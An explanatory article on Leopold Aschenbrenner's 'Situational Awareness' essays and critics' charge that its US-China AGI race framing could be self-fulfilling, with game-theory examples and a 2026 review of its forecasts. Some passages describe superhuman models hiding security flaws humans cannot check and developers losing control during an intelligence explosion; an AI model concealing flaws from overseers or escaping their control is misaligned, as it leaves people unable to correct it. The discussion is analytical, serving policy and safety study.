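# Critics of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" as a self-fulfilling AI race narrative, and the replies

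## What does "Situational Awareness" say about China and a government AGI project?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, reported by The New Atlantis in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI considered this a leak.

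Aschenbrenner forecast that AI could do the work of human AI researchers by 2027, and that the United States and China would compete for a technology that could overturn the military balance. He urged the United States to stay ahead. Critics object that such a forecast can help start the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument at length. Others point to the AI investment fund he launched alongside the essays. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called him "not a disinterested party".

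Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people across most fields. Aschenbrenner uses a more specific test, which is whether a system could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. The race narrative is the view that the United States and China are competing to reach AGI first and that the loser's security or survival is at stake. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that becomes true, or more likely, because people believe it and act on it. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money.

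### From trend lines to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner bases his 2027 date for AGI on extrapolation from past progress. His first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. He estimates that each had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and he compares the change in ability to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. His best guess for the next four years was another five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He also expected "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work on one problem for weeks. He argues that another jump as large as the one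 from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He adds that the error bars are large, and that progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train on.

The next step is the automation of AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calculates that the AI chips he expected by 2027 could produce about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) every hour. He supposes that a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour. Even with half the chips reserved for experiments, that gives the equivalent of some 100 million researchers working day and night. He argues that they would make research ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He doesn't claim a millionfold speed-up, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. The result would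 be an "intelligence explosion" that ends in superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Bradbury argued that they lack computing power, and that automated researchers would run into the same limit. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. He also describes a slower scenario, in which AI automates research piece by piece and reaches a tenfold speed-up in 2028 or 2029.

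### Why the United States would need a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argues that whoever gets superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had technology some 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 of its own dead and at least 20,000 Iraqis killed. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough.

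Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner needs a further argument. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors. He sketches these possible technologies more than he estimates when anyone could build them, and his claim that months could be decisive rests partly on them.

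Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was behind but could catch up by building more computing capacity or by stealing American algorithms. Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he reckoned that Huawei's were only two or three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He thought American companies' unpublished algorithms might be worth a tenfold or hundredfold advantage in computing power, and that the companies' security was so poor that Chinese intelligence could steal them.

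In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it wasn't yet fully convinced that AGI was near. He didn't say that it was already trying to build AGI, but he expected it to take AGI seriously as AI advanced. He compared counting China out to counting Google out after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

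The case for a lead rests on safety as well as fear of Chinese dominance. Developers in 2024 controlled their models largely through human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner argues that this stops working when people can no longer judge the output. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, human raters can't tell whether the code hides a security flaw. With gradual progress, developers could find and fix such problems one at a time while the systems were still weak. In an intelligence explosion, they might go from systems they can check to systems they can't in less than a year, and the first serious failure they notice could already be a catastrophe. He hopes that developers can align models somewhat smarter than people (that is, make them reliably do what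 their developers intend), and then use those models to work out how to align their successors. Developers may need to stop to check the results, or move much of the available computing power from making models stronger to making them safer, and a lead would give them time to do so.

Developers can slow down without being overtaken only if nobody is close behind them. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If the United States were two years ahead, it would still lead by a year and a half. With a lead of only two months, it would end up four months behind, and on his view of the military stakes that could mean being behind for good. He expects that a government in that position would not wait. He calls a margin large enough to leave time for safety work a "healthy lead", and puts it at one to two years. The same margin would let officials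 turn AI towards defence if somebody invented a new weapon of mass destruction, or give them longer to think.

A lead over China would leave time to slow down, but someone would still have to decide to do so. Competing American companies would have to slow down together, and Aschenbrenner doubts that they would. Officials would also need to know roughly how far ahead they were. He imagines them considering a three-month pause because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

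Theft is central to Aschenbrenner's argument because it could erase the American lead overnight. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called "weights". A rival that copied the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner warned that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He wanted them to tighten security immediately and, with government help, move towards data centres cut off from outside networks and researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring. He answered the objection that this would slow research by arguing that the country is better off keeping an advantage that grows at 90% of full speed than having all of it stolen.

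### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected a government-led AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He calls it *The Project*, which is also his chapter title, and models it on the Manhattan Project. He predicts a turn on AI like the one on Covid in the spring of 2020, when American officials played down the virus for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects this turn to come after a few more leaps in capability and some frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies inside an AI company could be the final trigger.

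Aschenbrenner suggests that AI companies might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud-computing firms, so the government would not necessarily own the result. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), reads this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That reading goes further than the text, although Aschenbrenner says that literal nationalisation might happen.

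Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why private companies should not run an AGI project. He argues that they cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that their chief executives should not command what he regards as the most powerful weapon ever built, just as they should not command nuclear missiles. He also compares managing an intelligence explosion to fighting a war, because decisions would come too fast for ordinary regulation. He isn't confident that the government would do it well, only that start-ups would do worse. He proposes a close alliance of democracies, modeled on the secret wartime agreement between Britain and the United States to pool their nuclear work, to develop superintelligence. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

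### Treaties, pauses and a deal with China

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also understand what they stood to lose by coming second. Any party could start a secret crash programme, and if a lead of a few months is decisive, the others could not catch up. By contrast, the arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. An agreement to hold no nuclear weapons at all would be far less stable, because the first side to break it would have an overwhelming advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way, at least in the period around superintelligence.

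The conclusion depends on the premise that a few months could be decisive. In Aschenbrenner's own slower scenario, or if armies needed years to turn new inventions into weapons, a country that cheated would gain less and the other side would have longer to respond. He also claims that governments will race partly because they fear that others will.

Aschenbrenner also rejects a general pause, and says he argued against one while others in the field were calling for it. But the six-month delay in his healthy-lead argument is a kind of pause, so his objection is to pauses that would make the United States lose its lead.

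In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would negotiate with China only once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he thinks ultimately rested on American military power. He believes China would agree because it would know it could not win. But he also expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, since a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the gap becomes permanent. The United States would therefore have to make its offer after its lead was beyond doubt but before China decided to attack.

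### Forecasts and recommendations

In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter, Aschenbrenner names his position "AGI realism". He sets it against the "doomers", who in his view ignore the threat from authoritarian states, and against the "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who want AI to advance as fast as possible and in his view don't really believe in AGI. AGI realism has three tenets:

- superintelligence is a matter of national security;
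- America must lead;
- "We need to not screw it up", by which he means that the dangers are real but manageable if serious people prepare for them.

The first tenet is a judgement about what the technology is, and the other two are advice. The whole series mixes judgements with advice in this way. Aschenbrenner forecasts that AGI will arrive around 2027, that the Chinese government will then make an enormous effort to compete, and that the American state will step in. He recommends that the United States keep its lead, that AI companies lock down their secrets and work with the military, and that they build their largest data centres in America rather than in Middle Eastern dictatorships. A reader could accept all the forecasts and still reject the advice, for instance by concluding that a coming race is the best reason to start talks early.

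Aschenbrenner himself distinguishes prediction from advocacy. He presents the series as the single most likely scenario, says parts of it are almost certainly wrong, and writes of the government project that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". But in the same chapter he calls The Project the only sane option and argues that if it is inevitable, it had better start early. An official who believed the forecast would have a reason to start the project sooner. His treatment of China also mixes prediction with advice. He tells readers to plan on the assumption of an all-out Chinese effort, which may be prudent even if that effort is unlikely, but is not evidence that it will happen.

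Aschenbrenner expects the American and Chinese governments to take AGI seriously mainly because of the technology itself, including AI that writes software, companies worth $10 trillion and trillion-dollar data centres. Essays like his own have no obvious part in this account. Persuasion plays a larger role in his history of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the American government responded by setting up a committee. The committee achieved little at first, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, months after a British report had concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

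## Can describing an AI race help to start one?

In July 2024 Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published *Against Aschenbrenner*, the fullest statement of the charge that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he predicts. Futerman argues that expert communities have significantly influenced how governments saw past dangers, and that people who work on AI safety could do the same. Aschenbrenner had written that the few hundred people who saw what was coming in AI might go down in history like "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Futerman takes the comparison as a warning. Szilard and Oppenheimer helped bring the atomic bomb into existence, then tried and failed to make the world safe from it. Teller later helped persuade Washington of false claims about Soviet capabilities.

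### How a danger becomes a security issue

Futerman relies on securitisation theory, which comes from the study of international relations. In this theory, a danger counts as a security threat only when someone with authority describes it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts the description. Governments can then take measures that people would normally refuse, such as confining everyone to their homes during Covid. In Futerman's invented example, if a country builds a coal plant near its border and the smoke kills ten of its neighbour's citizens a year, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

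It also matters whom people think they are protecting. National securitisation presents an issue as a threat to a nation's survival, and it usually leads to military competition. Humanity macrosecuritisation presents an issue as a threat to all humanity, which gives states a reason for joint restraint. In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears compared the two across ten cases, including nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that the appeal to humanity failed when the great powers saw an issue mainly as a matter of national survival. Futerman counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes for the appeal. The biggest failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would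 not give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs.

In these cases, the national framing and failure often go together, but it is harder to tell which causes which. Distrust between two governments may lead them both to talk about national survival and to refuse to cooperate. The cases also differ in that the atomic bomb offered a military advantage and the ozone hole did not. Sears's definition is a further problem because it counts an appeal to humanity as a failure only if states then do too little about the danger. Futerman had argued from this that national securitisation was dangerous by definition. When a reader objected that definitions can't prove facts about the world, Futerman agreed that he had worded the point badly.

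Futerman calls Aschenbrenner's series a clear case of national securitisation. He counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", he finds only one that clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity, and three that refer to an "existential race" with China. The counts support his view that Aschenbrenner writes mainly about protecting the United States and its allies. But Aschenbrenner also spends a whole chapter on keeping control of superintelligence, which he can discuss without using the word "humanity", so the counts are a poor way to judge how seriously he takes other dangers. They also can't show whether China is a threat or how the series affected its readers.

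Aschenbrenner calls his account of a government project descriptive. Futerman calls it performative, meaning that telling the story helps make it come true. He thinks the Project is unlikely unless officials come to see AGI as a matter of national survival, and that Aschenbrenner is trying to persuade them that it is. He also expects this belief to be hard to undo. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" that didn't exist. For Aschenbrenner's healthy lead to be useful, a government would have to treat AI as a national emergency to win the lead, then stop doing so to use it for safety.

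A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Leicht argues that AI companies will adapt to predictions like Aschenbrenner's, and that this is one reason to doubt the government intervention Aschenbrenner describes.

### When a forecast changes the choice

A simple example shows when a story about a race could start one. Two countries must each decide whether to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

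| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. On average, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is at most 1/2. If officials put *p* at 0.4, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so they hold back. Suppose an influential essay then convinces them that *p* is 0.6. Holding back is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so they race. The rival sees this and has a reason to race too. A forecast could therefore come true even if it was wrong when it was written.

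This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 4 − 3*p* and holding back 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. A story about the rival's plans makes no difference in this case, because the country would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

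An essay can also change what officials think the payoffs are. An official who came to share Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would be militarily decisive might value racing alone at 4 instead of 2, and would then race even if their opinion of China had not changed. But if Aschenbrenner is right about the military advantage, that official has learned something true.

### Would the essay alert China?

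The American political writer Richard Hanania worries more about American policymakers reading Aschenbrenner than about Xi Jinping reading him. He argues that if they came to see AI mainly as a national security issue, China would copy them. He thinks governments often look to their peers for what is normal instead of working out what would serve them best. China in particular has often borrowed Western ideas, from communism to the alarm about population growth behind the one-child policy. Hanania thinks the surest way into an arms race is for both sides to believe they can't avoid one. He recalls a class in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer said that he sometimes told people in China that conflict with the United States was practically inevitable.

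Hanania's main evidence comes from biotechnology. China restricts genetic enhancement more tightly than the United States does, although Western supporters of the technology have warned that China would soon be engineering cleverer children. After Western ethicists protested, China imprisoned He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited baby, for three years. Hanania suggests that if Western governments had spent 20 years discussing genetic enhancement as a security issue, China would probably have taken it up.

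AI might be different, because it makes money and anyone can see it improving. Aschenbrenner expects this progress to get China's attention whatever anyone writes. Hanania answers that if superintelligence is only two or three years away, China might notice too late to mount a crash programme, and an early warning could give it the time it needs. He accepts that longer timelines would call for a different analysis.

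In a June 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Aschenbrenner that people in China would read the series, and that Aschenbrenner was himself worried about China waking up to AGI. Aschenbrenner agreed that they would read it and called this "a tough trade-off", but said that "to some extent the cat is out of the bag" because people were already thinking very seriously about AGI. He had held similar views a year earlier but said he might not have published them then, partly because fewer people were taking AGI seriously. He now thought that much more of American and allied society had to wake up, and said, "My hope is more people here will read it than in the PRC."

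Aschenbrenner had little evidence about Chinese readers. A few minutes earlier he had told Patel that he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI and had little sense of what Chinese elites were thinking. His answer also misses Hanania's point, since a large American readership is what Hanania fears. Aschenbrenner said that getting the Project would require "a broad bipartisan understanding of the challenges". This is hard to reconcile with his claim to be describing something that will happen anyway, because it means he was writing partly to build support for it.

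Some of his critics agree that the rivalry already existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, writes that beating China was one of the few goals both parties in Washington shared, and that they already applied it to AI without understanding the stakes. But a government can want a general lead in technology without running a crash programme to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner could have pushed American policy towards such a programme even though he didn't start the rivalry.

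Staying quiet about AGI is also risky, because if AI companies are as easy to steal from as Aschenbrenner says, China could catch up without anyone having warned it. Most of his critics share this worry. Hanania calls better security an easy improvement and suggests making it quietly. Futerman thinks governments could bring it about through ordinary politics, without declaring a national emergency. Mowshowitz wants steadily increasing security and doesn't trust the companies to provide it themselves. He adds that as long as China can steal the trained models, the race is always potentially close and there is no point in writing better software faster. Basic security therefore doesn't depend on the race narrative, but the most expensive measures Aschenbrenner proposes might, because he thinks companies would need the government's help with them, and Congress would find it hard to pay for them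 quietly.

### Is winning better than mutual restraint?

Critics and defenders also disagree about which payoffs are closer to the truth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. The paper assumes, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. It doesn't defend these premises, but argues that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous for the country in the lead.

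The danger of war comes first. A decisive advantage over China would have to include the power to defeat its nuclear deterrent. If China saw an American project getting close to that, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman look for ways out and find none that helps the case for racing:

- China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race.
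- The United States might hide the project, but it would be hard to conceal that much construction and electricity use.
- China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

The risk of theft makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if they can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

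Even without a war, the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead is likely to become decisive only if AI improves too fast for anyone else to catch up, which would also give developers the least time to learn how to control it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow Americans as over China. That would make a coup much easier, and the United States could lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

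Aschenbrenner accepts some of this. He expects strong incentives for a first strike, and in the Patel interview he suggested that the threat of nuclear retaliation would probably protect data centres. But he concludes that the United States needs a bigger lead, while Katzke and Futerman conclude it needs an agreement.

In their own illustration, Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back against a racer 0. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, holding back is the better choice unless the chance that the rival races is above 8/9. That helps the case for a treaty, because inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation. It also weakens the charge that the essay is self-fulfilling, since moving *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would no longer change the decision. To change it,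 an essay would have to persuade officials that a Chinese race was almost certain. Aschenbrenner's advice to plan for an all-out Chinese effort comes close to that.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that would race. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers the two outcomes equally bad and therefore goes ahead. It would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, so its decision again depends on what it believes about China.

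Aschenbrenner's view is closer to the case in which racing is always the better choice. He thinks people can probably learn to control superintelligence, and that a country which broke a treaty would gain a decisive advantage. If both are true, each side might cheat even if it expected the other to comply. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes both countries want to dominate each other. If each mainly fears the other, it has less to gain by cheating. He also doubts that a country could easily break a treaty, because data centres are large buildings that others can watch. He thinks it would be crazy not to try hard for a deal. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect a superintelligence project to be easy to spot, but they concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

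Futerman also accuses Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning about pauses. In his reading, Aschenbrenner rejects a pause because AGI is a matter of national security, and treats AGI as a matter of national security because a pause won't work. This is partly unfair, since Aschenbrenner does argue that any treaty would be unstable. Futerman's point about cost is stronger. If AGI is as expensive as Aschenbrenner expects, perhaps only a government that believed its survival was at stake would pay for it. Without that belief, AGI might take much longer, and a pause would mean giving up an expense that governments had never wanted. This assumes that private investors wouldn't fund it. Futerman also thinks a deal would be easier now than in 1946, because neither side has superintelligence to give up. He responds to the objection that there is too little time by pointing out that the Baruch Plan took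 only a year to draft and negotiate, though that plan failed.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence may be only 5 to 15 years away. He thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it is likely to kill everyone. On that view, a country would gain nothing by racing alone. Bensinger saw little interest in AGI from the Chinese government in 2024 and accused Aschenbrenner of "imagining a future problem into being". He wants the United States to lead an international ban. As a first step, he would confine advanced AI development to a few monitored computing centres, with the same rules for every country that joined. One reader thought it wildly improbable that every important government would come to believe the risk was so high. Bensinger replied that governments ban things all the time, whereas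 Aschenbrenner's plan needs a large bureaucracy to make several scientific breakthroughs in a few years.

The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how likely people are to keep control of superintelligence. A government confident of control will already see a great prize in racing, so a story about China will matter less to its decision. A government that isn't confident will prefer mutual restraint, but a story about China could still frighten it into racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

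### The framing and the argument

Some critics object to how Aschenbrenner persuades people even when they accept his forecast. One reader who agreed with many of his factual claims still felt that he had written the series to "meme a narrative into existence". The reader disliked the suggestions that only a small elite understood AI, that the outcome was inevitable and that early believers could get rich. Another reader answered that these were mostly factual claims, and that anyone who thought them false should explain why. The first reader replied with the example of a trading firm that is asked about its finances and says that its engineers are brilliant and the market is bound to rise, which might be true but wouldn't answer the question.

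Another critic, who doubts that AGI is near, complains that Aschenbrenner divides people into those who are awake and those who are asleep, which makes disagreement look like ignorance. The critic also objects that Aschenbrenner presents China as a country that has to steal American ideas and yet could overtake the United States. If AGI is not close, the critic argues, Aschenbrenner's advice would have the government spend public money on huge computing clusters and close off useful research for no good reason. One reader replied that the criticism was about "vibes" and that it gave no argument that AGI was far off. The critic had argued that language models can't plan their own learning, but this argument concerns when AGI will arrive more than whether the United States and China would race for it.

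In the summer of 2024, a reader of Futerman's essay defended the framing on political grounds. Donald Trump looked likely to return to office, and the reader thought that Trump's running mate, JD Vance, saw AI safety as a "woke" cause. The reader argued that national security officials might be the only people who could get Republicans to take AI safety seriously. Futerman was also pessimistic about a second Trump administration, but he replied that national securitisation had such a poor record that it could undermine existing safety work.

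A forecast may also be worth publishing even if it does some harm, because other people can then correct it. Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner is dangerously wrong about how easy superintelligence will be to control, but thanks him for setting out his beliefs in enough detail for others to argue with. This defends publishing the forecast more than how Aschenbrenner presented it. He told Patel that he was very uncertain, and that he often told the single most likely story because "it's important to be concrete and visceral about it". A vivid story helps readers imagine an unfamiliar future, but if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, the chance of a race depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Aschenbrenner could have given the same forecast while explaining what would make a race less likely.

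## Has the race come about, and did the essay contribute?

By 2026 the American and Chinese governments both treated AI as a strategic contest. But Aschenbrenner had specifically forecast an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI and a government-led project in the United States. In mid-2026 there was little public evidence of the Chinese effort, and the American project had not begun. Officials in Washington read his essay, but there is little published evidence that it changed policy in either country.

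### How the forecasts have held up

In March 2026 a reader whose views on AI the essay had influenced used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to grade the essay's predictions. Claude checked the main claims against evidence from the web, and Google's Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. The reader wrote the prompts and worked on the presentation but left the analysis to the models. This was a quick way to cover a long essay, but Anthropic and Google both compete in the race that their models were assessing.

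Claude judged revenue to be Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure Claude found was $60 billion. Someone objected that the forecast was off by less than a factor of two with months still to go, and the reader agreed that the score was harsh. Claude thought Aschenbrenner's most serious mistake was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He had expected them to fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting lead. Another reader's running scorecard puts the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the leaders.

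The first version of the grading said little about China. One commenter pointed out that an arms race was central to Aschenbrenner's argument and saw no sign of one. The commenter said that Chinese companies only distilled foreign models (trained their own on the outputs of stronger ones), had not made a competitive chip, and had not stolen any weights with the state's help. If copying is so cheap, the commenter added, a race might never start. Claude replied that this was too strong, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made real technical advances. Claude also cited $2.5 billion in chip smuggling and Linwei Ding's January 2026 conviction for stealing Google's chip secrets. These are signs of rivalry and theft, but people also steal chip designs for ordinary commercial reasons.

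A second commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which counts somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour, but saw little sign of a Chinese push to build AGI by spending heavily on computing power. The Chinese government had even discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help Huawei. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably want every good chip it could buy. The lack of known thefts of model weights is weaker evidence, since a successful theft might stay secret.

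Dubach, whose check runs to 21 May 2026, also finds that Aschenbrenner predicted technology more accurately than politics. Aschenbrenner wrote that models would soon master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the best score was then about 60%. By May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94%. He also expected models to improve by thinking for longer, and OpenAI released its first model of this kind a few months after the essay.

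American chip policy went against Aschenbrenner's advice. He had asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?", implying that the answer was no. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Developers plan to expand one site in the Emirates to 5 gigawatts. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China if the American government took a 25% cut, and in January 2026 officials stopped refusing such sales by default. The American government was therefore offering China chips that the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying. This is hard to reconcile with a race in which both governments think their survival depends on reaching AGI first. Dubach treats the political verdict as provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines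 run to 2028 or later.

### Is "race" the right word?

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is under way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He quotes the phrase "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" from a March 2026 White House document. He also cites an article in which China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, calls for more work on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets.

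Ferguson compares the present to 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China, worried about an American cyberattack, might try to take control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories before falling further behind. He wants the two countries to negotiate arms control now. His evidence of American ambition and Chinese insecurity is stronger than his evidence of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI.

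Ferguson cites Anthropic's May 2026 estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, which Anthropic was lobbying for. He later writes as if the United States already had that advantage. He also says that China is behind in advanced chips and in the performance of its best models, but does better at generating electricity and building data centres quickly.

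Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said so in a 2023 interview, a year before Aschenbrenner's essay. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal. These statements support the view that American and Chinese companies are competing to build AGI, but they don't show that the Chinese government shares that goal.

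Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, dislikes the race metaphor because it implies a finishing line and a decisive prize for the winner. He quotes the technology writer Dan Wang, who thinks Chinese companies are behind, but not by years. If an American company built superintelligence, Wang expects the Chinese to follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Roggeveen adds that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. His answer depends on whether AI will be more important than nuclear weapons and whether the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

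The competition may also be more about using AI than inventing it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China gains valuable data by using AI across its factories. Open models reduce the computing power this requires, so American controls on training chips may not stop China from building an advantage. This would be a serious economic rivalry with no moment at which one side wins.

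### Who in Washington read the essay?

Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, and that Aschenbrenner spoke privately with some policymakers. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media in September 2024. The essay had also reached specialists in national security law. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published in Lawfare that August, disputed the claim that AGI was imminent.

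Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read the essay and decide to act. He later worried that people who wanted to accelerate AI whatever the consequences would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. But Fortune named no official who changed a policy because of it. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the essay's ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies, and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them well.

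The essay may still have mattered by bringing those ideas to people outside the companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. This is useful evidence about the debate, but it comes from outside observers, not from an official explaining a decision.

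### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The likeliest example of the essay's influence is a recommendation made five months after it appeared. It came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It called for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Defense Department to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

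The proposal closely resembles Aschenbrenner's Project, and the essay could have influenced it, since the report was current to 11 October 2024. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues and argued that they should expect China's progress to surprise them. He didn't mention the essay in the published interview. He compared the plan to the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project, because the government had used contracts with industry for both.

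The recommendation leaves out much of what was distinctive about Aschenbrenner's plan, including superintelligence and a lead that would leave time for safety work. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken first said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, then acknowledged that there were risks. If the commissioners did take the idea of a race from Aschenbrenner, they left out his reason for wanting a comfortable lead.

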